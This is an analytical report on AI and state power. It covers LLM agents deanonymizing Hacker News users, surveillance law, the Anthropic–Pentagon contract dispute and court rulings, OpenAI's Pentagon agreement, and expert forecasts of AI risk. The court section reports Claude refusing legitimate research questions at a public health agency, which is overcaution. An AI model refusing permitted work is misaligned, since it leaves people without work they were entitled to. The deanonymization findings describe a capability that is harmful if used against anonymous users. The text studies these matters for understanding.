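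Bought data extends these systems to people the government has never investigated. Many phone apps record their users' locations and sell the data to brokers, who resell it. In 2025 ICE bought access to software that can search such data for phones in a chosen area. The data usually doesn't include names, but a phone that spends every night at the same address is easy to link to a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

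### Finding the person behind an anonymous account

Lermen and his co-authors tested whether AI could do something similar with writing. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had AI agents try to identify each person. The agents correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

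At $1 to $4 per account, trying to identify every account holder in a forum of 100,000 people would cost $100,000 to $400,000. Lermen and colleagues say the AI agents used clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, so the main change is the lower cost. Investigators used to reserve this work for a few important targets.

The success rate would probably be lower for careful users, because someone who openly links an account to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide. In a harder test, the researchers used a different method to match accounts that discussed films in separate Reddit communities. It found only 2.8% of the matches when they required 99% of its answers to be right. The agents were also less successful with transcripts of anonymous interviews with scientists. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agents seem to have identified 9 correctly and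 2 wrongly, although nobody could fully confirm the matches.

A government can often order a company in its own country to reveal who owns an account. Using AI to identify account owners therefore helps it most when the company is abroad and refuses, for example when an exile criticises the government on an American social network. Private companies, stalkers and criminals gain even more, because they never had the power to demand a name. The technique gives them a power that used to belong mainly to states, and it extends that power beyond states' own borders.

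### The case for these tools

Police forces and security services argue that they have too much data to examine and that someone can die if they miss something. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in 2021 that AI could help its analysts find child abusers and human traffickers in more material than people could search unaided. A murder inquiry may have to examine months of messages from several phones, and a model that finds the relevant ones in an hour could save a victim or clear a suspect. Supporters also argue that software can filter out innocent people's messages before any officer reads them.

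Some reported results are impressive. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its face-recognition vans scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, contributed to over 900 arrests and produced ten false alerts, a false alarm rate of about 0.0003%. This is thousands of times lower than the 1% in the illustration. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou had led officers to a fugitive within 17 minutes.

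Recognising a wanted person's face is easier than predicting who will become a dissident or terrorist. With face recognition, the police already have a photograph of the person they want, and an officer on the street can check a match within minutes. A system that predicts behaviour from messages has to rely on vague signs that many harmless people share, so its false alarm rate is likely to be much higher, and it may take years to learn whether an alert was wrong.

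In 2014, an official US oversight board found no case in which a programme that collected most Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It judged that a separate programme, which targeted specific foreigners abroad, had been valuable. Language models might make mass collection more useful by finding plots that earlier software missed, but no agency has published evidence that they have done so.

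### What the law covers

American law restricts what the government may demand from companies more than what it may buy from them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate did not. Agencies can therefore buy records that they would need a warrant to demand, which is one reason AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon led to a dispute about surveillance.

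Congress and the courts wrote many of the existing rules when agencies still lacked the staff to make sense of data bought in bulk.

The European Union has stricter rules on face recognition. Its AI Act bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Since February 2025 it has also banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. Even then, police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. The rules for searching recorded video are looser. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, so it leaves out the agencies that hold the most intercepted messages.

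Britain has no equivalent law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Police forces responded with clearer policies and kept using the technology.

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed intelligence agencies to intercept messages in bulk only if there were safeguards at every stage. The court treated the intrusion as growing from the collection of messages, through automatic searches, to an analyst reading the results. Those stages are harder to separate when a language model summarises every message at the start, because the model may produce a file on someone before any analyst decides that the person is worth investigating.

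## Contracts, access rules and court cases over who controls the models

An AI supplier can use its contracts to forbid uses that the law allows. The US Defense Department accepted such limits from Anthropic until late 2025, then demanded that the company drop them all. The dispute led to two lawsuits and thousands of pages of public records. It is the best evidence so far on whether an AI company can restrain a powerful state that uses its model.

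### Four contracts and a new condition

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on military operations, threats and its plans for adopting AI. Staff from all four companies would join officials in simulated crises, and Google would report on how America's adversaries use AI.

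The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. A supplier that helps write a customer's strategy has some influence over policy, even if it cannot veto any use of its product.

Anthropic started before the other three. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

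Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two prohibitions. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not alter it or shut it down. The government did not dispute this evidence in court.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" condition into every contract for AI services.

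The two sides agreed on most military uses of Claude. Claude helped to rank targets in Iran, which Anthropic's terms allowed because people still approved the strikes. The terms also gave foreigners no protection from surveillance.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that American voters elected the president who appointed Hegseth, while nobody elected Dario Amodei. If one company may forbid a lawful use it considers too risky, another could forbid the use of its model to defend an ally in a war it opposes. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that military operations become uncertain when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

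Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a statement to the court that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He argued that an officer facing an incoming missile could not wait for a company to answer the phone. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond these usage limits.

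The Pentagon also argued that the limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If he was right, Anthropic's terms would hardly have restricted the Pentagon, but that also suggests Anthropic had little to gain by insisting on them.

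Amodei replied in emails to Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine the location records that agencies buy without a warrant into files on millions of people. Parnell's assurance would cover this only if the Pentagon's lawyers considered it mass surveillance.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

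Anthropic is better placed to judge its model's reliability than to fix surveillance law, because it tests Claude and knows how the model fails. Congress, which is also part of the elected government, is the proper body to decide what agencies may do with bought data, but it had not closed that gap in the law. In the meantime, "all lawful uses" would let the department's own lawyers decide much of what the law means, often in secret.

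### What existing rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some kinds of weapon before the department develops or fields them. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and because the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, it does not require a person to approve every attack. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

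The European Union has a much broader AI law, the AI Act, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act still covers the civilian business of a company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies, and it covers police who borrow an army's system for ordinary law enforcement. A European army that used a language model to rank targets would have to obey the laws of war and its own country's laws, but not the AI Act.

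Suppliers' contracts matter more in military work because these rules leave so much open.

### The deadline and the blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", that Amodei's concerns were understandable, and that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Alternatively, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

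Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws.

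The Pentagon still kept negotiating. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close", two days after writing a four-page memorandum that described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

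Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the three judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against courts managing the supply of vital technology during a war.

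On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond first, and gone beyond what the law allowed. The government's explanation had also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed model, the government argued that the company might poison a future update. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before approving it. She also noted that the government accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model, which left only the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

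The company told the court that if the measures returned, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and billions of dollars in total revenue for 2026.

The D.C. Circuit then ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the different results depend largely on the wording of the two laws.

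| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissenting judge |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
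| Result | Cancelled the designation and stopped agencies from enforcing Trump's order | Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

The law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

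*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, summarises the evidence that persuaded the judges. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The refusals at the agency were apparently those that Lin described at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. These refusals show that a model can refuse legitimate work, but they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

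This ruling weakens one of the main safeguards that theorists have proposed, which is to train models to refuse unlawful orders. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for training refusals into its model if the Pentagon reasonably fears that the model will not perform tasks "the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". The officials who make that judgment could be the same ones planning a coup that the model was trained to refuse.

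Armies have a legitimate reason to want predictable tools, and a supplier could train a model to refuse orders for reasons unrelated to the law. Testing each version before use reduces this problem, but no set of tests covers every order an officer might give.

The case continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could be used against any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their objection that Hegseth had reached his "conclusion first and justification later". On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek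 (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those are few cases to base a forecast on, and the court had not yet announced a decision.

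A victory would restore Anthropic's right to compete for work, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again. BBC News reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". According to excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had refused.

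OpenAI says it still prohibits three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies heavily on technical control to enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the software that screens their use, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work.

The weapons clause may forbid very little. It prevents the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI replies that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This is a good answer for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for weapons that stay connected.

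OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause after criticism. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance, including with personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the models without a new agreement.

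The addition supports Amodei's claim that existing law left a gap, since a ban on unlawful surveillance would not have covered bought data. It also shows that a supplier can get stricter terms in a contract than Congress has managed to put into law. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an operation against foreigners that also collected Americans' messages might be allowed. Like Anthropic's terms, the ban does not protect foreigners.

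OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies. The published text gives a date for Directive 3000.09 but elsewhere refers only to "applicable law". Biddle concludes that the agreement ultimately permits whatever the government considers legal. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, leaving outsiders to trust the company and the Pentagon. Without the full contract, outsiders cannot determine whether later legal changes would loosen the limits.

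Anthropic's terms had clearer prohibitions, but OpenAI has more ways to enforce its own. OpenAI's software could block a forbidden request if it recognised one, whereas Anthropic could not have seen the request. Much misuse would still be hard to recognise. For example, a request to merge two lists of names looks the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters.

OpenAI's control over its deployed models could also become a legal weakness. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated a supplier's influence over a model's behavior as a possible supply chain risk, and OpenAI has more of that influence after deployment than Anthropic did. If OpenAI blocked something the Pentagon wanted, it could be designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic was.

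### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, with a section on "OpenAI Mission Models", which were to be national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The released text does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably means few or no safeguards.

OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the document was apparently an earlier Pentagon draft. He said OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

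These denials are open to doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, recorded OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

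Officials may also have released the wrong file. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives it a reason to be suspicious of the company, but the lawyer's statements are on record.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording. The records are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, but weak evidence that OpenAI promised one. The later contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

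That contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the records on Google and xAI, but it had not yet received those companies' agreements for classified networks, where an oversight section would be most likely to appear.

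### Companies as gatekeepers

The Pentagon has alternatives when one company objects. Most customers have far less power, and a company can refuse to sell them its strongest capabilities.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic offers its later model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, and to approved customers as Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

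The companies have a sound reason for this, since it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get an equally capable model. But the companies choose which defenders get access, as they do with biology models. A hospital in Nairobi that runs much the same software as a large American bank may never hear about the programme. It has no vote or contract, and probably no court in which to complain.

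Anthropic gave governments preferential treatment, briefing senior officials on Mythos before offering it to anyone outside the company and later giving government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos in spring 2026. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was removing Claude from its systems at the time. In October, the former officials' brief still cited the Defense Department's interest in Mythos as a reason not to exclude Anthropic.

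Approved access gives governments and companies something to bargain with. A government may tolerate a supplier it distrusts if nobody else can match its model, and a company that offers officials early access may hope for friendlier treatment. Fable's buyers and the public take no part in those talks.

### Who could do without whom

The Pentagon depended on Claude when the dispute began, and it kept using Claude in the Iran war after Trump's order because no replacement was ready. It had reportedly stopped just over seven months after the order. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so by October the Pentagon could probably have downloaded a model nearly as capable as the Claude it had been using in February.

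Anthropic could not exploit even those seven months, because it had no way to switch the model off and Hegseth had already threatened to compel the company to supply it. Microsoft did withdraw services from an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, but that unit had moved its data elsewhere.

One company's refusal also does less to stop a government than one official's. Suppose four companies sell comparable models, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing a demand. A government that needs only one supplier would fail only if all four refused, which is about 6% of the time. If it instead needed four officials to cooperate, each with the same independent chance of refusing, it would fail about 94% of the time. Competition among suppliers, which protects customers from a company that abuses its position, also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses on principle.

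In practice, the companies' decisions are not independent either. Google, OpenAI and xAI all reached agreements for classified networks after seeing how Anthropic was treated. That treatment probably made refusal seem riskier, although Google had already dropped its own restrictions on military work.

Anthropic's refusal forced the government to defend its position in court, where the public learned how little control suppliers have over deployed models. It also drew attention to OpenAI's contract, which led OpenAI to tighten it. There is no public evidence that the refusal changed what the military did.

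A company would have more power if no rival or open-weight model could do the same work as its own, or if it ran the model itself and could withdraw it at once. Mythos may briefly have met the first condition, and OpenAI's cloud agreement meets the second. Claude Gov met neither, so the Pentagon's success in replacing it does not show that a state could always replace a supplier whose model was much further ahead of its rivals.

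Even a willing supplier may not know which military operations its model was used in. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know.

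## Expert surveys, forecasts and public opinion

Researchers have asked specialists for numerical forecasts of what might happen next. In one large study, AI specialists answered questions about 24 kinds of risk. In another, biologists and experienced forecasters answered questions about epidemics.

### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, they see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous colleague, and the written reasons help them notice when they have misread a question. But experts may also simply drift towards the majority.

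For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

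Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. Of the 272 participants, 84 claimed expertise on weapons and cyberattacks, 80 on the concentration of power, and 96 on a category that combined disinformation, surveillance and censorship.

### What the experts expected

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% without new countermeasures and 12% with them. For the concentration of power, their estimates were 18% and 11%.

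Surveillance and influence were not among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. The experts estimated a 5% to 10% chance of a catastrophe in that category if countermeasures are taken.

Experts of every specialty could also name up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 27% of them, followed by the concentration of power (24%) and by disinformation, surveillance and influence (22%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

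The experts expected countermeasures to cut the danger from weapons and the danger from concentrated power by about 40% each. One of them called the concentration of power "stubbornly persistent" because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues argue that this problem needs remedies such as competition policy and labour protections, and that safeguards inside a model cannot solve it.

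The panel gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Preventing the concentration of power would therefore depend on the companies and governments that could gain from it.

### What counted as a catastrophe

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But an outcome could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and any of the following was enough:

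- more than a million deaths
- a financial loss of more than $100 billion
- the global collapse of democracy, or an authoritarian system that nobody could remove
- a total surveillance state

MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* reports that the experts were also told to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. An expert who expected costly hacking but few deaths could therefore assign many points to "catastrophic". One expert treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Others may have been thinking of a pandemic when they assigned points to the same level.

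The concentrated-power category was just as broad because it included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert pointed to the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market, and another worried that dominant firms would drive AI start-ups out of business. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that someone uses AI to seize a country.

The weapons category covered both national weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. National programmes could concentrate power while individual misuse could spread it, so a high rating for the category does not show which outcome the experts expected.

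The averages can also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, including those from concentrated power. In a hypothetical panel of 80 experts, if 64 put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the other 16 put it at 70%, the average would be 18%, although four-fifths of the panel thought it unlikely.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, objected that the study did not ask how likely the same harms were from all causes, not just AI. Democracies have collapsed without AI, and some experts may have blamed AI for events that would happen anyway.

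### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

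The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked how that estimate would change if AI reached various abilities. For a scenario in which a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median was 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, such an epidemic would happen about once in 333 years at 0.3% and about once in 67 years at 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

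The institute also asked about countermeasures. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. They thus expected these measures to remove almost 90% of the added risk.

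However, the AI part of this package also required the most advanced models to have closed weights. That condition is not met, because developers now publish open-weight models only months behind the leading closed ones. Imposing it would mean banning the release of such models, which would give the owners of closed models more control over everyone else's access to AI.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result for attacks by individuals. It estimated that the annual risk of an epidemic could rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and if a study of attack planning also found a significant effect. This estimate and the earlier one support each other only weakly, because both depend on expert judgement.

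### After the condition was met

Most participants expected a model to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, according to tests by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio. The institute concluded that experts were underestimating what the models could already do.

The institute put a similar question to a different group of 77 people later in 2025, after o3's result, and their median was again 0.3% a year rather than 1.5%. The question used a slightly broader definition, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. If the group had believed that o3's score multiplied the risk by five, their median should have been much higher.

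This second group also predicted the results of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. After learning this, 65 people estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

| Assumption | Median risk for 2028 | Who answered |
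|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 46 experts |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% | 46 experts |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 46 experts |
| The same, with both countermeasures | 0.4% | 46 experts |
| None, after o3 had matched the virologists | 0.3% | 77 experts and superforecasters |
| None, after the trial results | 0.2% | 65 of the same people |
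| Half of the participants in such a trial succeed at the core tasks | 1.3% | The later group |

Respondents largely agree that AI would increase the risk if it made beginners competent at laboratory work. The first group seems to have treated high test scores as evidence that AI could do this, but the trial suggests that they were weak evidence, at least for models from mid-2025.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the later survey's first round, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after respondents had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. Some may have learned from the evidence, while others may have moved towards the group.

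### How much the forecasters knew

Members of the Delphi panel needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or three substantial publications on AI risks. They did not need to know about military targeting or how police states recruit informers. About 5% of those who named their type of employer worked for a government. Of the whole panel, 79% came from Europe or North America, and few came from the regions where police have used AI surveillance most heavily.

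The organisers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who think AI is dangerous are probably more willing to spend three rounds rating its dangers, and more likely to study them professionally.

The epidemic study had more relevant specialists, since 59% of its experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But knowing the subject did not guarantee good forecasts. In the later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute compared three groups' predictions of the laboratory trial:

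| Group | Predicted success with the internet alone | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were much more accurate than the virologists but still predicted about three times the actual success rate with AI. The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the two groups. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but with only 17 virologists and a single trial, their poor result could partly be chance.

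These forecasters expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a test, but they also overestimated how much practical help novices would get from models. Someone who knew about only one of these errors might shift every estimate of AI risk in the same direction, upward for the first error or downward for the second.

Specialists in a danger tend to rate it higher than other forecasters do. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biorisk experts in a 2022 tournament generally rated a biological catastrophe as more likely than superforecasters did. Nobody can yet say which group was right. Forecasts of concentrated power are even harder to check, because they can't be tested in a laboratory and there are few comparable historical cases.

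### Why agreement is not an observation

When 80 people independently estimate the same quantity, averaging their answers largely cancels their random errors but not the errors they share. Most AI specialists read the same reports, follow the same news and know the same few experiments, so they may share errors. If a widely read paper exaggerated a danger, surveying 800 of its readers instead of 80 would not correct the mistake.

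Saeri and colleagues give a range of 12% to 25% around their 18% estimate for concentrated power. The range shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not show that the true chance of a catastrophe lies within those bounds. They say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies.

Beliefs also go out of date. The Delphi experts gave their last answers in November 2025, before the war with Iran and before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Axios linked the results to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which the experts could not have taken into account.

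The surveys are still useful for comparing risks and for learning what evidence would change people's minds. The epidemic forecasters, for example, said they would raise their estimates severalfold if a trial found much higher success rates. A new trial with 2026 models would therefore be more valuable than another survey about them.

### What opinion polls can measure

Opinion polls show what the public will accept, which matters because voters can limit what an elected government does with AI. But the answers depend heavily on the question. For example, pollsters studying the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could ask whether a private company should be able to stop the armed forces from doing something lawful, or whether the armed forces should be able to use AI to compile files on Americans without a warrant. Many people might answer no to both questions, so each side could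 claim their support.

Many respondents would also be judging technology they hardly know. Most participants in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, for example, had little knowledge or experience of AI. Opinions based on so little information may change quickly after a scandal or an attack.

Opinions on surveillance are especially hard to compare between countries, because people in an authoritarian state may suspect that the police will see their answers and say that they approve of being watched. Pollsters can partly avoid this with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I support government monitoring of private messages", and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% of people support the monitoring, and nobody has had to say which statements they agree with.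 If 80% say they support it when asked directly, the gap roughly measures how many are afraid to say otherwise.
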